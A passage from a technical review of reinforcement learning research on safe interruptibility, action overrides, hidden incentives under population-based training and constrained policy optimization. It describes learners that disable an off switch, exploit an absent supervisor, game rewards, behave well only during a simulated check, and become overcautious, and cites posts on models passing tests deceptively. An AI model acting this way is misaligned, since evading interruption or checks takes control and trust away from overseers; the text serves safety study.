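$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

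A learner is safely interruptible if the policy it learns while people keep interrupting it approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that Sarsa fails this test. In the first state, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action $b$ earns 0.9 and stays put. In the second state $a$ earns 1 again, but an interruption forces $b$, which earns 0 there. With a discount factor of 0.5, choosing $a$ every time is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, that policy's value drops to 1.75 or less. Staying in the first state with $b$ is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay there, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still learns to choose $a$.

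The difference comes from the same two targets as in the cliff example. Sarsa's target includes the next action even when the supervisor forced it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite world where every state can be reached from every other, as long as the agent keeps trying every action. Their simple fix for Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from $\pi$ instead of using the one the agent carried out.

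If interruptions took effect every time from the start, the agent might never try the blocked action and could not learn its value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$ rise toward 1 slowly during training. Their proof doesn't cover a safety filter that blocks an action every time from the start, because such a filter doesn't meet the exploration condition.

### The off switch and the whisky

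*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small worlds in which something other than the policy can decide the agent's actions. In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On the way it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button before it reaches that cell.

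*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same world, gives the payoffs. The direct walk takes 8 steps and earns 42, and the detour over the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted episode earns about −100, so the direct walk averages

$$0.5\times42+0.5\times(-100)=-29.$$

An agent that maximizes average reward should therefore press the button. Leike and colleagues want it to leave the button alone, and they judge it by a hidden score that counts only the episodes without an interruption. Walking directly to the goal scores 4 points higher on this measure than pressing the button first.

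In the whisky world, the agent can gain 5 points by drinking from a flask on the way to gold worth 50. After it drinks, 90 percent of its actions are random. Walking around the flask takes 6 steps and earns 44. The straight path through the flask takes 4 steps and would earn 51 if the agent could follow it, but with mostly random actions it averages about 1. Here the designers want the agent to account for the change to its actions.

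Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy gradient method with a learned value estimate, and Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning. Both used small networks with two hidden layers and trained for a million steps on each of 20 random seeds, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the seeds. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. In the whisky world, Rainbow drank the whisky, but it walked around the flask when they replaced its Q-learning target with Sarsa's. They didn't run A2C there because it has no separate exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

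Comparing the two versions of Rainbow is more useful than comparing A2C with Rainbow, because the two versions differ only in the target. A2C and Rainbow also differ in how they explore, whether they reuse old experience, how they scale rewards and which update rule they use.

Rainbow's indifference to the off switch also depended on two settings. First, Leike and colleagues had to change the code so that when an interruption replaced the agent's action, Rainbow updated the value of the action carried out, not the one the network had proposed. If the proposed action is updated instead, "walk on" appears to lead to a long wait half the time, so its value falls. Second, they turned off Rainbow's usual practice of adding up rewards over several steps before using its value estimate, because with three-step sums the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. These sums include the rewards that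 followed random actions, so they make Q-learning behave somewhat like Sarsa. Deep Q-learning at its usual settings may therefore respond to overrides more than the theory suggests.

In four other worlds, where nothing overrides the agent, A2C (a policy gradient method) and Rainbow (a form of Q-learning) failed in the same ways. In a boat race that gives 3 points for each arrow tile crossed in the right direction, both agents moved back and forth instead of completing laps. In another world, a supervisor takes away 30 points for stepping on a certain tile but is present only half the time. Both agents learned to take the shortcut over the tile when the supervisor was absent. These failures are cases of specification gaming and constraint exploitation.

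### A decision process with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put interruptions, whisky and other changes to an agent's actions into one model. An ordinary decision process has states, actions, probabilities for the next state, rewards and a discount factor. They add a function

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s),$$

the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The agent learns $\pi$, the *virtual* policy, while the world responds to $\dot\pi(a\mid s)=P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the *empirical* policy. In an ordinary decision process they are the same. The function takes the whole policy as its input, so it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would act elsewhere before letting it proceed.

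Reinforcement learning has several standard definitions of the best policy, and in an ordinary decision process they are all equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that they stop being equivalent once something modifies the agent's actions.

Black-box optimizers such as evolution strategies and genetic algorithms compare policies by total reward, which already includes the effects of any overrides. The best policy is therefore the one that earns the most reward with overrides in place. A policy can score higher by avoiding places where overrides happen, or by acting differently there so that it doesn't trigger them.

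**Q-learning.** At convergence, the values satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

which doesn't contain $P_A$. In the off-switch world, suppose the agent reaches the interruption cell and the supervisor holds it there. The update lowers the value of the action it was made to take, not the value of walking on. The cell before takes its value from the better of the two, so the direct walk still looks as good as it would with no off switch. Langlois and Everitt prove that the result is the best policy for the world without the override, even though all the training took place with the override on.

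Sarsa's target uses a next action, which could be either the agent's own choice or the supervisor's override. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws this action from the agent's own policy $\pi$. Once exploration fades out, Virtual Sarsa learns the same policy as Q-learning.

**Empirical Sarsa.** This version uses the action that was carried out next:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\cdot\mid\pi,s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

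The interruption cell's value is now an average of the values of walking on and being held, so any route through it loses value. However, the agent still picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$, which is the value of $a$ *if it is carried out*. The agent therefore accounts for overrides in later steps but not for an override of the action it is about to choose. For example, if a supervisor brakes whenever the agent tries to accelerate on a wet road, Empirical Sarsa could learn to avoid wet roads but could still choose to accelerate when on one.

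Langlois and Everitt prove that all three value-based methods converge when they store values in a table and try every action in every state indefinitely, except that Empirical Sarsa may have no stable policy to converge to. In their example, the supervisor replaces the best action with a bad one if the policy always picks it. The action is then a poor choice, but it becomes the best one again when the policy picks it less often.

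### What the four learners did

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in the off-switch and whisky worlds. For black-box reward maximization they used UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adjusts the size and shape of its noise as it learns and repeats evaluations when scores are unreliable. They trained each learner 15 times in each world (an appendix says ten). The table gives the prediction for each learner and the final behavior:

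| Learner | Accounts for later overrides | Accounts for an override of the current action | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Disables it | Avoids |
| CMA-ES | Yes | Yes | Disables it | Avoids |

The last two columns show the trained policy's most likely move at its first real choice, either toward or away from the button or flask. The behavior did not always match the theory during training. Late in the off-switch runs, virtual Sarsa began to press the button more often, and individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think this came from the fixed learning rate they used in that world, where a gradually falling rate had been far too slow.

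They also made the whisky world easier. They shrank the grid to four cells by two and, because random steps do little harm on such a small grid, made most of the random actions lead away from the gold. This strengthens the penalty for drinking, so the experiment provides little evidence about how bad the whisky must be before a learner avoids it.

No learner did what the designers wanted in both worlds. In each world, once the agent enters a certain cell, something other than its policy decides what it does. A learner whose objective includes such changes will learn to avoid the damage from the whisky, and for the same reason it will learn to disable the off switch. A learner whose objective excludes them will accept interruption but also drink the whisky. The reward function does not distinguish legitimate supervision from damage.

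A designer who knows which action changes the agent should avoid and which it should ignore can convey this through how the program records actions. If the program records the action the agent proposed before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the random behavior as part of the world and will avoid the flask. If it records the action carried out after an interruption, Q-learning will leave the switch alone. The same agent could then behave well in both worlds. This works only when the change depends on the agent's action probabilities in its current state, not on what its policy would do in other states.

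In a third world, the supervisor first checks the agent in a simulation. All 100 runs of each learner matched the theory, and only CMA-ES learned to behave well during the check and game the reward outside it.

The prediction for evolutionary methods depends on testing each candidate on enough episodes. With one episode each, a genetic algorithm can favor lucky candidates, as in the earlier shortcut example. Candidates that ignore the button and escape interruption get 42, against 38 for those that press it, so the next generation will mostly ignore the button even though this lowers average reward. An evolution strategy that uses ranks would get almost no signal, because half the time a candidate that ignores the button beats one that presses it. Langlois and Everitt started CMA-ES with 100 evaluations per candidate and found this more stable than starting with one evaluation.

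### Where a policy gradient falls

An agent's behavior in these worlds depends on the objective that its learning method satisfies at convergence, and in particular on whether that objective includes the effects of the override. Leike and colleagues linked the difference between their agents to whether a method is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behavior it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. The experiments also don't show a general difference between evolution and reinforcement learning, since empirical Sarsa, a reinforcement learning method, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary one, made the same choices in both gridworlds. Some methods combine two objectives, as when population-based training selects among Q-learners by their total reward.

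Langlois and Everitt didn't run a policy gradient in the off-switch, whisky or simulation worlds. Where it belongs can be worked out from the REINFORCE update. Write $u_t$ for the action the policy proposes at step $t$, and suppose that any override depends only on the state and on $u_t$. The probability of a whole episode is then a product of many factors, and the only ones that contain the parameters $\theta$ are the probabilities $\pi_\theta(u_t\mid s_t)$. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

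$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward, after any overrides. This is REINFORCE with credit going to the proposed actions. It climbs the same objective as an evolution strategy, so it should press the button and avoid the whisky. A2C did press the button.

Crediting the executed action makes Q-learning indifferent to interruption, but it doesn't do the same for a policy gradient. The agent decides whether to go to the button before it reaches the interruption cell, at a step that nobody overrides. The update for that decision uses the return that follows, which still includes the −100 from interrupted episodes. Crediting the wrong action distorts what the policy learns inside the interruption cell, but correcting the credit doesn't remove the incentive to press the button.

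Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could be made safely interruptible. One standard correction is to multiply each episode's reward by

$$\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\dot\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

with $a_t$ the executed action. In the off-switch world, if the policy always walks on, this gives uninterrupted episodes a weight of 2 and interrupted ones a weight of 0. The direct walk then averages 42 and beats the button. With its proposed actions replaced by executed ones, a policy gradient could use this weight, and an evolution strategy could put it straight into its score. Either family can therefore learn as if the override were absent. The correction needs to know the probability of each override, and it breaks down when overrides are certain. Dropping interrupted episodes is simpler, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can bias the learner. The warehouse robot, for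 instance, would be judged on dry days only.

The two families behave differently when an override depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the action it proposes. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one such test, which has a single state and three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override mostly picks actions to which the policy gives low probability. CMA-ES learned to put 65 percent of its probability on the worst action and 2 percent on the best, and it received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and received −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the best and middle actions and received −0.54, the lowest of all.

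Langlois and Everitt didn't explain REINFORCE's behavior, but the argument above doesn't apply here because the override now changes with $\theta$, and REINFORCE leaves out that part of the gradient. An evolution strategy includes it automatically because it only compares scores. If a supervisor approves or blocks an agent based on its whole policy, an evolution strategy should therefore be more likely than a plain policy gradient to learn how to get approved. This difference comes from the optimizers themselves, although the only direct evidence is from a world with one state.

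### Overrides with deep networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with deep networks. Updating the value of one action in a table doesn't change the others, so Q-learning can learn each value separately. In a network, an update after an interruption also changes the values of similar states and actions. The theorems don't cover this effect. They also describe only what the agent has learned at convergence, and people stop training large networks long before then.

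Research on safety filters provides some of the missing evidence. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of filter with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms, on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. For on-policy methods, they suggest crediting the reward to the action the agent proposed, because these methods should learn from actions their own policy chose. They say that crediting the executed action may suit off-policy methods better. But according to Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this choice also determines whether Q-learning takes the override into account.

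Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened improved performance in the experiments. Such a penalty is reasonable when the agent cannot tamper with the filter. In the off-switch world, a penalty attached to the proposed action would give even Q-learning an added incentive to press the button.

A filter can also hide unsafe tendencies. Suppose it reduces any motor command above 1 to exactly 1. Commands of 1.4 and 1.8 have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the one closer to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and shows that a policy can keep proposing unsafe actions while the filter makes it look safe. This matters if someone later removes the filter. The paper also supports the derivation above by proving that, for methods such as A2C, treating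 the filter as part of the world or as part of the policy gives identical updates. Both versions credit the proposed action with the reward earned after filtering.

An evolution strategy gets no signal from such commands either, because its copies all score the same. It tends to drift in directions that don't affect the score, and that drift could push the proposed commands further past the limit, but this is only a prediction.

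Overrides can also make agents overly cautious. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose only reward is −1 whenever a supervisor stops them. In one task, the supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground. A method that also kept the agent close to an earlier, partly competent policy landed successfully. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, so the excessive caution came from a reward that didn't include landing.

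Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) applies Langlois and Everitt's model to conversations in which a partner may reinterpret a suggestion before acting on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the off-switch world for language model agents.

Even a policy that has learned nothing from overrides may behave differently after one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of recent observations. While a supervisor flies the drone, this memory fills with the results of maneuvers the policy didn't choose. The drones were more likely to collide after their policies regained control. A network designed to account for interruptions cut those collisions by 74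 percent without making uninterrupted flights worse. The gridworld agents have no such memory, so tests on them can't reveal this kind of failure.

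## Population-based training and incentives that gradient learning leaves unused

One way to constrain a learner is to train it only on immediate results. If a news recommender learns only from whether it predicted the next click, nothing in its training rewards it for changing what readers will want next month, even if that would make them easier to predict. Population-based training (PBT) can remove this limit without changing the reward, because it also copies learners that score well, and their scores can include the benefits of having changed readers' interests earlier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this happens.

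### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

A learner's outputs sometimes change the inputs it receives later, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. The designer may want this, as when a good collision alarm leads to fewer collisions in its own data. The shift is a problem when a recommender becomes more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. In a complicated task, a learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive because it never learns how, so they built two tests simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it.

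### A game against one's own last move

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The designer wants an agent that ignores the future, so defecting is the intended behavior. The inner learner is REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so it credits each action only with the reward from the same step. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of cooperating.

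The gradient always favors defecting, because cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 whatever the last move was. But if a policy stays about the same from one step to the next, its average reward per step is

$$p-\frac p2-\frac12=\frac{p-1}{2},$$

which rises with $p$. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5.

If selection compares total reward over ten steps, a cooperator finishes 4 points ahead of a defector that started from the same position, because it loses 0.5 ten times and gains the extra 1 nine times before the interval ends. Over $T$ steps the lead is $T/2-1$, so the cooperator is behind after one step, level after two and ahead from then on. Selection therefore keeps the behavior that the gradient pushes against, although both use the same reward function.

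The gradient toward defecting is also weak when the agent almost always cooperates. The expected update is the learning rate times $p(1-p)/2$. This factor is 0.125 when the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but only about 0.005 when it cooperates 99 percent of the time. Selection can therefore copy a committed cooperator well before the gradient changes it.

In the experiment, PBT adjusted the learning rate and scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. That score already includes the benefit of having cooperated one step earlier. Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always learned to defect, but with PBT they often learned to cooperate, especially with short intervals and large populations. Krueger and colleagues plot these results as curves over training and don't give a single failure rate. Short intervals allow more rounds of selection, and large populations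 are more likely to include an unusual learner. Under the experiment's starting distribution, about 1.4 percent of learners begin with more than a 90 percent chance of cooperating. A population of 10 has roughly a 13 percent chance of including one, while a population of 1,000 should include about 14.

Agents also learned to cooperate when selection happened after every step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a policy that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher. In their example, one of five cooperators switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over one of them. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it is now playing against its own earlier defection. If the example continues under the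 same rules, both defectors soon earn −0.5 on every step, and PBT replaces them with copies of the cooperators.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop of REINFORCE that maximized the summed reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, consistent with the arithmetic above. A longer horizon can therefore reveal the incentive even without PBT's copying.

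The other test is a prediction problem. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no randomness at the next step. Doing so adds a little over 0.25 to the squared error now but removes the first number's whole variance from the error at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test as well, but PBT with large populations often failed it.

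### Q-learning can fail without selection

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and 10 percent random exploration failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs. In the failed runs that Krueger and colleagues describe in detail, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, and the failure persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

The agent can't see its last move, so it keeps one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent defects repeatedly. Each defection after the first earns −0.5, which soon pulls the estimate back down, and the agent returns to cooperating. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07. If the agent could observe its last move, it would learn separate values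 for the two rows of the table, and defecting is better in both.

These failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues set the agent's previous move to cooperation and gave it one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. Even so, the result is a reason not to rank optimizers by safety in general. Q-learning ignored the off switch in the gridworlds, as the designers wanted, but here it could learn to act on an incentive that plain REINFORCE ignored.

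### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5 in reward, but the extra 1 goes to the learner that arrives next. Because PBT compares learners with each other, cooperating helps a competitor, so selection favors defecting, as the gradient does.

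Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without PBT, except with a population of 10 and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. All 30 Q-learning runs passed with swapping.

### A simulated news recommender

The content recommendation experiment has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network picks an article to show first, and the user clicks on something. Users become more interested in the topic the network shows them, and more likely to return in proportion to their interest in that article. The network learns by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners with and without PBT, using the same random seeds, in 20 trials. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the less accurate learners with copies of the more accurate ones. It did not change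 the hyperparameters, so selection was the only difference between the two conditions.

Learners became accurate sooner with PBT. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single user type typically dominated after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommendations could cause more drift in this simulation even without selection for drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared PBT with ordinary training at equal accuracy. PBT caused less drift below 60 percent accuracy and more drift above it. This supports their view that stronger learners gained accuracy partly by changing their users. However, the comparison averages over all learners and time steps, so differences in when each group reached a given accuracy may have contributed to the result.

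Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under PBT. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, and a recommender that suits one set of users may not suit another.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) used this simulation again with 100 random seeds, keeping PBT but changing the score it uses for selection. One version scores each recommender as if users still had their original interests, so a recommender gains nothing in selection by changing them. Two other versions estimate how interests would have developed without the recommender's influence. All three reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time. Because the change was made to the selection score, this is good evidence that selection caused part of the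 drift.

Swapping did worse in Farquhar and colleagues' runs than in the original ones. It slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end, which they attribute to swapping making the recommenders more accurate. They also found that a recommender that picks articles at random causes some drift, because users come to like whatever they see, and removing the incentive can't remove that drift. Their study extends the original but does not repeat its main comparison, between training with and without PBT.

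### How far ahead selection looks

Selection also has a limited horizon. Jaderberg and colleagues describe PBT as greedy and found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Lowering it improves a network's score immediately, so PBT lowers it from the start, and the network ends up worse than one with a good hand-made schedule. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) attributes the greediness mainly to PBT replacing learners before a slow strategy can produce results.

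The same limit should apply to hidden incentives. If the extra point in the prisoner's dilemma arrived 20 steps later, a learner that began to cooperate would be 5 points behind after its first ten-step interval, and selection would probably remove it. In the original game the benefit arrives after one step, so selection can favor cooperation even with very short intervals. Short intervals made failure more common in Krueger and colleagues' test, but they could make it rarer when an incentive's benefit takes longer to arrive.

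### When people do the selecting

Researchers who train several models and keep the best one also run an outer loop of selection. Krueger and colleagues point out that PBT has more control than most such loops because it copies parameters as well as hyperparameters, many times during a run. A typical sweep selects once, at the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost every plain REINFORCE run ends in defection, so a sweep would rarely have a cooperator to choose. Starting each new run from the best earlier model increases the risk because it amounts to a slow version of PBT.

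The effect of selection also depends on what the score measures. A sweep scored on a fixed set of test questions gives no advantage to models that influence their future inputs, because a model can't change the questions. A company that chooses between recommenders in a live trial lasting several weeks does give an advantage to those that influence their future inputs, even if each recommender learned only to predict the next click.

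Language model developers mostly work with fixed tests. According to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually tune settings over consecutive runs, and population-based training is little used in post-training. Xu and colleagues trained eight models in parallel by reinforcement learning and selected among them using held-out validation tasks. When training on logic puzzles started from poor settings, eight independent runs averaged 40.9 percent on the test late in training. Copying the better models without changing the settings raised the average to 70.1 percent, and changing the settings as well raised it to 76.4 percent. Selection among partly trained models can therefore have a large effect on its own.

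Their experiments measured accuracy and task completion, so they don't show whether selection revealed any hidden incentive. They do include one harmless case of selection using a setting that gradient learning never adjusted. The population could change the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, during evaluation without changing it during training, and this could improve a model's chance of being selected.

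The risk would be greater if models generated the conversations used to train their successors. The forum post *AI mistake seeding* speculates that if graders then rewarded corrections generously, selection could favor models that plant easy mistakes for later versions to fix. The post reports no experiment.

Selection can also work in the designer's favor. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical case in which 10 percent of training attempts produce a model with the intended goals, and a test passes 90 percent of those models and 10 percent of the others. If developers discard every model that fails and try again, half of the models that pass will have the intended goals. If they instead train against the test as a penalty, the share would stay near 10 percent by the post's estimate, because a bad model needs only a small change to pass. The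 test would then be much more useful for selecting models than as part of the training objective. The benefit depends heavily on the success rate and the test's accuracy. With a 1 percent success rate and a test that good models are only twice as likely to pass, selection raises the share to just 2 percent.

The example also assumes that a model's reasons for passing are unrelated to the selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that this assumption could fail for a capable model that wants to be deployed. Repeated checks by developers would tend to remove models that openly chase reward, but might keep one that behaves well only to pass. And if developers use each failure to decide what to try next, the attempts are no longer independent, so developers can gradually fit their training methods to the test.

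## Evolutionary and gradient methods on constrained control tasks

Selection can weaken a constraint or help to enforce it, depending on what the selection score includes. Researchers can test this on simulated robots by giving evolutionary and gradient methods the same numerical cost limit. At least two studies have done so, and in both, the method with an evolutionary component met the limit more often. But neither study isolates the optimizer's effect, and gradient methods differ so much that the choice of baseline could determine the result.

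### Why a Lagrangian multiplier oscillates

The Lagrangian multiplier rises while cost is over the limit and falls while cost is under it, so it acts as a running total of past excess. If a robot has been over the limit for some time, the growing penalty eventually brings its cost back down. The multiplier peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost lower, and the robot earns less reward than the limit allows. The multiplier then shrinks for as long as the cost stays under the limit, so when the cost climbs back, the penalty is too weak to keep it from going over.

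A simplified model shows what controls the size of these swings. Let $x$ be the cost minus the limit, and $\lambda^*$ the penalty at which the policy has no reason to change its cost. If the policy responds to the difference at rate $a$, then

$$\dot x=-a(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot x=-a\eta\,x.$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction. If $a=1$, $\lambda^*=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and training starts at the limit with no penalty, the cost swings between 10 above the limit and 10 below it, completing a cycle about every 63 updates. If $\eta$ is a hundred times smaller, the swings are ten times as large and last ten times as long. Real training has some friction, because a policy stops changing once it suits the current penalty, but it also has noise and delay.

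The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, PID control, which adds terms for the current excess and its rate of change. In the model, the term proportional to the current excess acts as friction, so the swings die out. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes the ordinary multiplier and PID as special cases. Setting the multiplier to its exact best value at each step doesn't help because, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that value jumps between extremes. With the policy held fixed, the objective is linear in $\lambda$, so the best value is zero when cost is under the limit and the maximum when it is over.

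Some methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network can penalize safe areas near hazards. A robot trained this way could become too cautious in those areas.

### How CPO can overshoot

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a method (CPO) that calculates a new multiplier at every update, so it carries no total of past excess. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy that solves

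$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage for reward and $A_C$ is the advantage for cost, meaning how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average. The left side of the cost constraint is the new policy's predicted cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, within a trust region.

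The prediction can be wrong because it uses the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the resulting cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With their settings, $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, the overshoot can reach about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. A robot that pays a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of only 200, so the bound rules out nothing unless $\epsilon_C$ is below roughly 0.03. CPO's good record in their experiments is therefore mostly an empirical finding.

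The practical algorithm adds further approximations. It treats cost as linear in the parameters, then shrinks the step until the estimated constraint holds. If no nearby policy appears to satisfy the constraint, it takes a step aimed only at lowering cost. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that noisy cost estimates can misplace the constraint boundary, so a step that looks safe may break the limit.

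To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues usually constrained the cost plus the predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, so the true cost ended up lower than the constrained total. CPO nearly met the limit even without this adjustment.

### Costs against the limit

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. They used a simple point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, in five combinations of robot and task, with 5 seeds for the point robot and 10 for the others. The constraint limits were 5 or 10 for Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 for Gather.

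CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks and held it almost exactly there in the two with the point robot. The Lagrangian baseline used the same kind of trust-region update, so the two methods differ mainly in how they set the multiplier. The baseline's final policies usually complied, but checking only those would miss that its costs went too high or too low during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust.

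Later benchmarks give CPO a more mixed record:

- Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained on navigation and speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 6 seeds and 10 million steps. CPO exceeded the limit in one of the navigation tasks, SafetyPointGoal1.
- *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports three runs per method with a limit of 0.5. CPO settled roughly within the limit in two environments, where PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier failed to converge. In four others, neither method converged within a million steps.
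- Yu and colleagues (2026) report that all six of their test settings met their budgets for average cost.

All these results concern average cost, not the cost of single episodes. The benchmarks also leave out evolutionary methods. For example, *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine planning and scheduling problems but tests only on-policy algorithms from a standard library for safe reinforcement learning.

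### Ranking candidates by cost, then by reward

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the constraint into selection. Their method keeps a probability distribution over policy parameters, for example a Gaussian, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw $n$ parameter vectors, run each policy and estimate its average reward and cost.
2. Sort the candidates by cost and take the $k$ cheapest, where $k$ is a fixed share $\rho$ of $n$.
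3. If any of these $k$ is over the limit, use all $k$ as the elite group.
4. If all $k$ comply, drop every candidate that breaks the limit and use the $k$ compliant ones with the most reward.
5. Move the distribution toward the elite group, giving more weight to members with more reward.

With 100 candidates and $\rho=0.2$, the method keeps an elite group of 20. While fewer than 20 candidates satisfy the constraint, it keeps those with the lowest constraint cost. Once at least 20 do, it keeps the compliant candidates with the highest reward. Applying Deb's rules for genetic algorithms would give the same elite group.

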